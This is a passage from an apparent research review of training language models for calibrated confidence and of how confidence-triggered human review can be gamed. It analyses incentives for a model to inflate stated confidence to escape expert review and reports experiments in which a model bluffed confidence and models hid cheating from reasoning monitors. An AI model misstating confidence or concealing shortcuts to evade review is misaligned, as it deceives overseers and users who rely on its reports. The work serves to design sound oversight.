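They trace the loss to a conflict between two gradients, the directions in which training moves the model's parameters. As described earlier, training for correctness makes confident-looking responses more common when they are right more often than others. If the model is overconfident, training for calibration makes them less common, and so favours responses that are more often wrong. In symbols, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be how confident the response looks, and let $\ell$ be the calibration loss at average confidence $c$. The overlap between the two gradients is

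$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

For an overconfident model the loss rises with $c$, so the overlap is negative whenever confidence and correctness are positively related.

This doesn't contradict the RLCR proof, which is about the best possible outcome, not the steps that lead to it. But the argument depends on two simplifications, one of which is that confidence is a fixed property of each response. Under that assumption, a model can lower its average confidence only by writing different responses. In practice, a model that states its confidence can lower the number without changing the answer.

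The derivation also treats the accuracy target as fixed while confidence changes. If right responses average 95% confidence and wrong ones 85%, turning a tenth of all responses from wrong to right raises accuracy by 10 points but average confidence by only 1. Learning to answer better therefore narrows the gap between accuracy and average confidence. If the target can also change and the loss is the squared gap, the overlap can't be negative. The proposition shows that a conflict can arise, but not that it explains RLCR's results.

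Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) as a remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker, and a separate confidence reward adjusts only those after it.

That second reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of whether the response was right (1 or 0) and the share of right responses in its group of eight. If five of the eight are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one. Including the group share makes the target less noisy, because a single right-or-wrong result is an unreliable measure of how likely the model was to succeed.

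As Tan and colleagues point out, this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. Because the penalty is the absolute distance from the target, not the squared distance, the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the more common target, 0.8, even though the honest report is 0.6.

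In tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy in mathematics, 4.3 points above RLCR, and its ECE was 0.128 against RLCR's 0.139. On three sets of programming problems it averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.2% for RLCR and 51.4% for ordinary RLVR, and its AUROC was about 0.01 higher than RLCR's on each set. When Ma and colleagues recombined the two rewards but kept the rest of the method, accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

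How far RLCR trails RLVR depends on the prompt RLVR was given. RLVR scored 60.4% with a prompt that didn't ask for a confidence. When the same model had to state one, it scored 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. In that comparison, RLCR did better on three of the five problem sets and worse on the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. On the 2024 AIME it trailed by 7 points, or about two problems. The programming results are stronger evidence of a loss, since RLCR scored lower than RLVR on all three sets.

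In a third measurement, by Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the RLCR reward scored within about a point of the correctness-only model on HotpotQA and BigMath, and 1.4 to 2.1 points below it on DeepMath. Another reward that meets all their conditions, but penalizes overconfidence much more severely, lowered the DeepMath score by 13 to 20 points. So a reward can make a model worse at its task even when it provably gives the model no incentive to fail. RLCR itself probably lowers scores by at most a few points, and the loss seems to occur mainly on difficult mathematics and programming.

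Separating the rewards is also not enough if confidence training comes too late, and two results favour teaching a model to judge its answers while it is still learning to produce them. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. DCPO lost 4.5 points of accuracy when its training relied on responses from older versions of the model.

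### Training for the review queue

These rewards compare the confidence in one answer with whether that answer, or its group, was right. But a review queue depends on how answers to different questions are ranked against each other. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore train directly on the area under the risk-coverage curve.

Their method, RLSR, pools 1,536 responses to 48 questions and ranks them by stated confidence. If $r$ is a response's rank from the bottom among $N$ responses, its weight is

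$$\alpha=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

Each response adds its weight to the reward if it is right and subtracts it if it is wrong. With four responses, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. An error in the most confident response lowers the reward about eight times as much as an error in the least confident one, because the most confident response is among the accepted answers at every level of coverage.

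With Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.56 after RLVR, 0.51 after RLCR and 0.44 after RLSR. Accuracy among the most confident tenth of answers was 45.5%, 53.5% and 66.0%, respectively. RLCR remained far better calibrated than RLSR, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 against 0.24, because RLSR rewards only the order of the confidence scores.

A medical test shows that this is far from practical use. Luo and colleagues took the models trained on HotpotQA, used 1,272 exam questions to choose a threshold that should give 75% accuracy, and applied it to 1,273 new questions. No threshold worked for the RLVR model. RLCR accepted 18 answers (1.4%), of which 13 (72.2%) were right, and RLSR accepted 38 (3.0%), of which 30 (78.9%) were right. These numbers are too small to show that either method meets the target. Doctors would still have to review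 at least 97% of the answers in both cases.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, could not reproduce RLSR's advantage over RLCR. RLSR had a larger (worse) area under the risk-coverage curve in all four of their comparisons. In mathematics, for example, the area was 0.217 for RLSR and 0.193 for RLCR. They had adapted RLSR to their own set-up, which may account for some of the difference.

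CARE bases its training rewards on confidence thresholds. It pools 384 responses and, for each of several tolerated error rates, finds the threshold that accepts the most answers without exceeding that rate. It rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and penalizes those below it. For wrong answers, it does the reverse. The reward or penalty grows with the distance between the answer's confidence and the threshold.

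CARE also rewards the model for varying its confidence scores. A model trained with RLCR still tends to give round scores such as 0.9. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so if more than 5% of the answers with the top score are wrong, no threshold can give a 5% error rate. On three sets of mathematics problems, the average share of answers a system could accept at a 5% error rate was 0.8% after RLCR and 42.4% after CARE, while accuracy was 73.1% with both. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the threshold reward but kept the reward for variety, the share was 16.3%, so a good part of the improvement came from breaking ties.

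The 42.4% is optimistic because it uses the best threshold for answers already known to be right or wrong. An organisation that had to choose its threshold in advance, with a finite-sample guarantee, would accept fewer answers. The gain also varies between models. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, CARE accepted only 0.7% of mathematics answers at a 5% error rate, but it accepted 58.2% on HotpotQA, where RLCR accepted none.

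### When the grader is wrong

Every method here learns from grades, and none of them can tell a wrong answer from one that the grader marked wrong by mistake. Suppose the grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. The chance that an answer passes is

$$p'=p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a$$

Under RLCR, the model does best by reporting $p'$, the probability that the grader accepts its answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts all right answers and a fifth of wrong ones, the best report is 68%. Testing the model with the same grader would show no calibration error.

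Systematic grading mistakes do more harm than random ones. If a grader always accepts a particular misconception, the model maximizes its reward by reporting 100% confidence in it, so training produces the confidently wrong answers that a confidence trigger misses. Since the expected reward is now $p'^2$, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to pass, even when another is more likely to be true.

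Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because grading errors had made training unstable. For HotpotQA they required an exact match with the answer key, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. The model therefore learned to predict the chance of a match rather than the chance of being correct. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs answers that software can check, which excludes open-ended writing and long conversations.

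Experts could grade such work, but hardly in the quantities that training uses. RLCR's run on HotpotQA had 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, or 640,000 responses to grade. An organisation with expert labels for only a small share of answers has to choose which ones to grade. If it uses the model's confidence to choose, an answer may go ungraded because the model reported high confidence. The proofs above then no longer apply, because they assume that every answer is graded whatever the model reports.

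## Does a model have reason to report honestly when the report decides what is reviewed?

Under RLCR, a model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly, but only because software grades every answer. Under a confidence trigger, experts grade only some answers, and the model's reported confidence determines which.

Suppose a policy model has a 60% chance of being right. Experts review every answer with a stated confidence below 0.8 and a random 5% of the rest. The developer applies the Brier penalty only to the answers that experts reviewed. An honest report of 0.6 always leads to a review, and its average penalty is

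$$0.6\,(1-0.6)^2+0.4\,(0.6)^2=0.24$$

A report of 0.8 has a higher average penalty when experts review it, 0.28, but they review only one such answer in twenty:

$$0.05\times\bigl[0.6\,(1-0.8)^2+0.4\,(0.8)^2\bigr]=0.05\times 0.28=0.014$$

Inflating the report cuts the expected penalty by 94% in this example. A report of 0.8 has a lower expected penalty than an honest report whenever the chance of being right is between about 3% and 80%. A model that minimised its expected penalty would therefore send experts only the answers it gave less than about a 3% chance of being right, and it would report exactly 0.8 for its other doubtful answers.

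This happens because a reviewed answer with a chance *p* of being right brings an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) even when the model reports honestly. More random audits hardly help. In the example, the model gets a lower average penalty by inflating its confidence until experts audit 86% of the answers above the threshold.

A bonus for every reviewed answer creates the opposite problem, because it can reward a model for understating its confidence. A bonus of 0.25 makes honesty the better choice for the 60% answer. But a model with a 90% chance of being right would gain about 0.15 by reporting just under 0.8, which guarantees a review, and 0.008 by honestly reporting 0.9. The review queue would then fill with answers that are probably right.

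### Dividing the penalty by the chance of review

A better remedy is to divide each penalty by the chance of review that came with the report. If π(*q*) is the chance that experts review an answer with confidence *q*, the expected penalty becomes

$$\pi(q)\times\frac{(q-p)^2+p(1-p)}{\pi(q)}=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The chance of review cancels out. In the example, inflation now costs 0.28 and honesty 0.24, so honesty wins.

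This method comes from research on forecasts that guide decisions. A manager might ask for the chance that each of several projects will succeed, carry out one of them, and never learn how the others would have gone. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that forecasters can have a reason to mislead a manager who always picks the project with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues later showed how to remove that reason by giving every project some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) gives the resulting score as an ordinary proper scoring rule divided by the probability that the chosen project would be picked.

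In a review system, "choosing" an answer means reviewing it, because the review reveals the outcome. Every answer therefore needs some chance of review, however confident the report. If experts never reviewed answers with a reported confidence above 0.8, such a report would never be penalized, whatever the weight.

Weighting each penalty by the inverse of the audit rate makes the penalties noisier. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time, and experts audit 5% of them. An audited wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.64/0.05 = 12.8, an audited right answer gets 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and unaudited answers get zero. These penalties average 0.28, compared with 0.24 for honestly reporting 0.6, but their standard deviation is 1.79. Detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 8,000 answers at each reported confidence, compared with about 240 if experts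 reviewed every answer.

Reducing the noise with shortcuts can bring back the incentive to inflate confidence. Capping every penalty at 5 would lower the expected loss from inflation from 0.28 to 0.124, which is again less than the expected loss from honest reporting. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group, as GRPO does, could also shrink the rare large penalties that the method depends on.

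### When the report attracts the check

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, found a similar problem with explanations. They asked a model to score how much each part of a question had influenced its answer. They then checked some of the scores by replacing the part each one referred to three times and counting how often the answer changed. The penalty was the squared difference between the score and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

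If most of the checks go to the parts that the model reports as important, a part with a reported influence of zero never gets checked. This gives the model a reason to report zero even when the part matters. Suppose replacing a part changes the answer half the time. A truthful score of 0.5 still has an expected penalty of 0.25/3 = 0.083 per check, because three trials give only a rough estimate. The model can avoid that penalty by reporting zero, since the part is then not checked.

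Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for an ideal agent from 4,000 measured cases. When parts were checked in proportion to their reported importance, the agent scored 63.1% of them truthfully and gave the other 36.9% a score of zero. When they added a bonus for each checked part that the agent had reported, the agent instead inflated the scores of parts with no influence. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the report brought the share of truthful scores back to about 98%.

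A 10% floor would not be enough for the confidence trigger in the opening example, where the model still does much better by inflating its confidence despite a 5% floor. The two tasks differ in how the penalty for honesty compares with the penalty for lying. In the explanation task, the penalty for honesty is at most 0.083 per check and zero for a part that always changes the answer, while the penalty for hiding such a part is 1. In the confidence task, the penalty for an honest confidence of 0.6 is 0.24 per review, and inflating it to 0.8 adds only 0.04. Random audits of confidence therefore need the weights as well.

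Auditing is simpler when one check can prove a lie. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that allocate help partly based on what applicants say about themselves. When everyone above a threshold score qualifies, the best policy is to audit at random, giving every applicant who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. If some lies were less likely to be audited, applicants would choose those. Without any audits, the agency can get truthful reports only if it ignores them when allocating help.

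In their model, a successful lie is worth 1, and a detected lie brings a fine *c* and no help. Lying stops being worthwhile when the chance of an audit reaches 1/(1 + *c*), so with a fine of 19, auditing 5% is enough. Equal audit rates above the threshold also make sense when confidence triggers review, but the fine can't be applied in the same way. One wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't prove that the model lied, because an honest model would get one in ten of those answers wrong.

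### When approval has a value of its own

The only reason considered so far for avoiding review is the penalty that follows it. A model may also benefit from skipping review, for example if training rewards it for finishing tasks without human help. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses forecasters who have this kind of stake in the decision.

In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor rents the hall at a 50% chance of rain, and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier penalty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% gains 0.04 by reporting 50%, at an expected loss of only 0.01. The same lie benefits a forecaster who believes the chance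 is anywhere between 30% and 50%, even though the scoring rule alone favours honesty.

Boutilier proved that truthful reporting is always a best choice only if the forecaster's payment equals a proper score minus the decision's value to the forecaster. The mayor would therefore deduct 0.04 from the payment whenever she rented the hall. A developer would likewise reduce the reward for every unreviewed answer by the value to the model of skipping review.

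To set the deduction, the mayor must know the forecaster's stake in each outcome. If she knows it to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The incentive to lie is strongest near the threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the decisions, so a small error in the deduction does limited harm. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the forecaster can still guess where the threshold is.

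### A higher bar that absorbs the inflation

A company that buys access to a model can't change its training rewards, but it can choose which reports to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what approval rule is best in that position. The model's reward has two parts, a proper score for accuracy and a prize for approval. With a Brier score, a model that has a chance *p* of being right and reports *r* gets

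$$\gamma\,q(r)-\beta\,(r-p)^2$$

apart from terms that the report can't change. Here *q*(*r*) is the chance of approval, γ is the value of approval and β is the weight on accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters.

An overseer wants to approve every answer whose true chance of being right is above some cutoff and no others. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that, as long as the prize isn't too large, the best approval rule always makes some dishonest reports worthwhile. If approval rises linearly with the report, all models away from the ends of the scale inflate their reports by the same amount under the Brier score. But such a rule can't approve everything above a cutoff and nothing below it. Any rule that separates the answers this way gives models just above the cutoff a reason to inflate.

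The inflation is predictable, though, so the overseer can set the bar above the true cutoff. The right bar is the report at which the penalty for inflation, for a model exactly at the cutoff, uses up the whole prize:

$$\text{bar}=\text{cutoff}+\sqrt{\gamma/\beta}$$

With a cutoff of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.01, the bar is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A model reports 0.9 only if doing so costs less than 0.01:

| Chance of being right | Penalty for reporting 0.9 | Best report | Decision |
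|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0225 | 0.75 | Review |
| 79% | 0.0121 | 0.79 | Review |
| 81% | 0.0081 | 0.90 | Approve |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | Approve |
| 95% | None needed | 0.95 | Approve |

The overseer approves exactly the answers it would approve if it knew every true probability. This holds for any mix of easy and hard questions. The rule would sort the answers just as well if approval rose steadily from 0% at a report of 0.85 to 100% at 0.90, instead of jumping at 0.90.

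With this sorting, the reported confidence no longer matches the chance that an answer is correct. The model now reports 90% confidence for every answer with an 80% to 90% chance of being correct. This does no harm if the report only decides which answers get reviewed, but a doctor who reads the number beside an answer will trust the answer too much.

The method fails when the prize is too large, because a report can't exceed 1. With a cutoff of 0.8, a model whose confidence is at the cutoff loses at most (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 by inflating its report. If the ratio is above 0.04, no bar on reports separates the answers that deserve approval from the rest. The overseer can then approve only reports of 1.0, and only a random share of those, which lowers the expected prize. At a ratio of 0.09, approving 44% of them puts the dividing line back at 0.8, but more than half of the answers that deserve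 approval still go to experts.

This is hard to apply because the overseer must know the ratio, which depends on how someone else trained the model. If the true ratio is 0.02 and the bar stays at 0.9, models with a 76% chance of being right will pass. Somebody must also score every report, including those on approved answers, which is the work a confidence trigger is meant to avoid. Random audits with weighted penalties keep the expected penalty the same, so the bar should still work for a model that maximises its average reward, though with all the noise described above.

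### Only a reputation to lose

In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) removes that penalty and leaves only the risk of losing the user's trust.

Their game has two rounds. In each, an AI agent learns whether its chance of success on a task is high or low and reports one or the other to the user. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent gets the fee even if it fails. The user finds out whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, and she updates her beliefs about both after each round.

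Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, meaning that it can't last if both sides respond sensibly to each other. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after reporting high confidence. An agent that was unlikely to succeed could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust by failing.

A dishonest agent bluffs more often when it has less to lose. It always bluffs if its reputation would survive one failure. If one failure would end the user's trust, an agent with a 15% chance of success has an 85% chance of losing the next fee, so it always bluffs only if it values today's fee more than 85% of tomorrow's. A more patient agent still bluffs some of the time, because if it never did, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, which would make bluffing safe again.

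A confidence trigger offers even less protection against inflated confidence than this game does. In the game, a confident report leads the user to delegate, which reveals the failure. Under a confidence trigger, a confident report keeps the answer from being reviewed, so without random audits an inflated score may never reduce trust in the model.

### What the language model in the game was told

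Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt gave its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging its own ability. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed the high figure on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%. When its true chance was 85%, it reported that truthfully 98% of the time.

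This result depended heavily on the prompt, which told the model to choose the report that would maximise its payoff, said it would earn 0.10 if the user delegated and nothing otherwise, and labelled the model "STRATEGIC". The prompt also explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. A formula stood in for the user. The experiment therefore shows that a model will misstate its confidence when its instructions reward and permit this, but it doesn't show how often a model would do so when simply asked for an honest number.

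The rate also varied with the wording. The 56% comes from a version in which the model first had to write down the payoff it expected from each report. In four other versions the rate was between 62% and 86%.

The written payoffs help explain why the model didn't bluff more. When they favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to accept a high report, it estimated the chance of acceptance at only 68% on average. It also overestimated how fragile its reputation was. A model that predicted the user's responses more accurately would presumably have bluffed more often.

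A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and did not tell the model its odds. Arghal and colleagues asked each question twice, once plainly and once within the game:

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
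| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy fell. The drop persisted when they shortened the prompt, removed the instruction to reason about the user, or lifted the length limit.

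The loss of discrimination matters more for a review queue. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, and 56% of the reports in the game were exactly 100%, so reviewers couldn't have used confidence to rank those answers against each other. When the model's plain confidence was below 60%, its report in the game was 60% or higher 65% of the time. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

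Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took the first experiment's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent distorts its reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss. When the same high report comes from both good and bad odds, no threshold on the report can separate them. The overseer in Lovén and Tarkoma's model can separate them only because every lie lowers the agent's payoff, and bigger lies lower it more.

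### When does a model have an incentive at all?

Suppose a hospital uses a fixed model and its experts correct the answers they review. These reviews don't change the model's parameters or the process that produces its next confidence score. The opening calculation describes such a model only if something in its prompt leads it to reason about the consequences of a report, or if its earlier training rewarded reports that avoided review.

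Evidence suggests that current models respond strongly to payoffs stated in a prompt and weakly to those they have to work out. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide influences when the rule rewarded hiding them, and switched to truthful reports under random checks. They adapted much less when the prompt described only the rule. Telling a model that low-confidence answers go to an expert is closer to describing a rule than to listing payoffs, so it may have little effect for now, though more capable models could work out the payoffs themselves.

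Training can produce the same reports without any such reasoning. Suppose a developer rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and counts every unreviewed answer as right. With the 60% answer from the opening example, an honest report leads to a certain review and earns 0.60 on average. A report of 0.8 earns

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0.6=0.98$$

Inflated reports would therefore become more common during training even if the model never wrote anything about reviews. This reward has no confidence penalty, and all the harm comes from counting an answer as approved when the experts say nothing about it.

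Training doesn't always find the highest-scoring report, however. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated small learning programs that forecast whether each of two urns was the desired type, which held mostly red balls, or the other type, which held mostly blue ones. The system chose the urn with the more favorable forecast and scored only that forecast, without the weights that make honest reports score best. A program that had drawn a ball from one urn could score higher by understating the chance that the other was the desired type, so that the system would choose the urn the program knew something about.

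In most of the single-program runs, the program still learned to forecast honestly. In others, it learned to understate its forecast for the second urn, but only after drawing a red ball. A blue ball made the urn it came from look worse, so the program would have had to lower its forecast for the other urn a long way to change the choice. A smaller lie only reduced its score, and because the program learned in small steps, it never reached the larger lie.

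A review threshold creates the same pattern of incentives. Raising a report from 0.60 to 0.65 adds a little to the penalty and doesn't avoid the review. The model gains only when its report reaches 0.80. But language models rarely move through the scale in small steps. They favour round numbers and already often state 80% or more, so training would only have to make an existing habit more common. These programs were also far simpler than a language model, so the result shows that a system can fail to learn an incentive, but not that it usually will.

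### Keeping the penalty away from the admission

Another approach is to reward the self-report separately from the answer. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with an account, called a confession, of whether it had obeyed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a violation.

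When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in the main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. But a model can confess only to faults it can recognise, so the method seems better suited to catching broken instructions and deliberate shortcuts than confidently wrong answers, which the model can't distinguish from its right ones.

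Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately isn't enough when confidence triggers review, because the stated confidence still determines whether an expert grades the answer. To separate the two rewards fully, the developer would have to choose the answers used for training at random, or weight them by their chance of review, and use the trigger only to decide which answers experts correct for users.

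Penalising a model's admissions can teach it to stop making them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning. The researchers advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

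*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

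Both cases concern cheating and shortcuts, not confidence scores, but a badly designed confidence trigger would create the same pressure. If experts correct only the answers with low stated confidence, and each correction lowers the reward, then a wrong answer that the model flagged as uncertain loses reward, while an equally wrong answer given with 95% confidence keeps it.

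## Do models ask for review when they are unsure?

Under a confidence trigger, a rule outside the model decides which answers go to experts. Many systems instead let the policy model decide whether to hand a question over. Which questions experts review then depends on two unknowns: the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, and how high that probability must be for the model to answer alone.

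In the running example, an outside rule with a threshold of 75% sends experts the 200 answers that score 0.60 and skips the 800 that score 0.95. If the model decided which answers to send, using the same confidences, it would send none with a threshold of 56%, the same 200 with a threshold of 81%, and all 1,000 with a threshold above 95%. Real models' thresholds differ by about this much.

### Measuring a threshold that nobody set

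In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. Each model made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

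To separate the threshold from the model's confidence, the prompt supplied a reliability figure. It might state, for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. The *implicit threshold* is the accuracy at which that line crosses 50%:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
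|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line predicts the model will escalate more than half the time even when its prediction is certain to be right. Some of the curves went up and down, so a single threshold describes them only roughly. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

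The prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. Under the cost rule described earlier, a threshold of 53% suits a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% suits one where it costs about eleven times as much. An organisation that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would change its threshold by that much without anyone deciding to.

### Working back to the model's confidence

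DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the same curves to infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy when the prompt doesn't state one. They measured how often the model escalated without a stated accuracy, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalates 30% of loan questions without a stated accuracy, and also escalated 30% when the prompt put its accuracy at 85%, its self-estimate is 85%.

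When these self-estimates were compared with actual accuracy, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of a model and a type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one type of loan to 27 points too high on one type of comment.

A model can also escalate often when it is confident. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but still escalated most of the time because its threshold was so high. The method assumes that a model treats an accuracy figure in the prompt the same way as its own belief. If it reacts more strongly to the figure, the self-estimates are inaccurate.

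### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. These are the shares of choices that matched the 75% rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
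| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change had much effect on its own. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight, even though the prompt contained the accuracy figure and the cost.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B appeared to solve the problem. The researchers trained it on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training examples.

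When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to the right choice. When an error costs only 4 times as much, the exact figure matters, and only 48% to 68% of the model's choices were right. So the training taught the model to do the calculation but not to judge how reliable its own predictions were. In ordinary use, nobody can put the accuracy figure in the prompt.

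### Does low confidence cause a model to decline?

Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round best predicted which questions it abstained on, with about ten times the effect of question difficulty. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, though stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than token probability did.

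To test for a causal link, the team used *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations, on Gemma 3 27B. They separately averaged the activations over 25 correct high-confidence answers and 25 correct low-confidence answers, then took the difference between the two averages. They added a small multiple of that difference to the activations while the model processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

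This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The team sorted the answers by how far the probability of the best option exceeded that of the "abstain" option, so the difference may include a tendency to abstain that is unrelated to confidence. Their estimate that 67% of the effect was mediated by confidence has the same problem, because it counts any change in the probability of abstaining as a change in confidence.

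A model that abstains based on its confidence can still choose poorly which questions to skip. When GPT-4o could abstain, it answered 434 of the 1,000 questions and got 134 wrong. Its accuracy on the full set was 63.7%, so 434 answers picked at random would have included about 158 errors. The token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.90, so its 434 highest-scoring answers would have included at most about 80 errors. The comparison is inexact because adding abstention as a fifth option changed some of the answers, but using the score to decide which questions to skip would probably have worked much better than letting the model decide.

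GPT-4o only partly followed instructions about how confident it should be before answering. The team told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any instructed threshold up to 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was 46%. With the same wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the instructed threshold reached 80%. The team had to generate 20 paraphrases of the instruction to find one that worked well.

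### A sentence of doubt

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) changed the models' written reasoning instead. Nine open reasoning models worked on questions that required combining facts and could answer alone or call a tool for help. Just before the end of a model's reasoning, the researchers inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue.

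In every test, models asked for help more often with the sentence expressing doubt than with the one expressing confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was 53 to 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. But these changes in whether a model asked for help had little to do with whether it could solve the question. A change counted as useful if the model ended up asking for help on a question it failed alone, or answering one it could solve. The median share of useful changes was 42%, only 2 points more than random changes would have produced.

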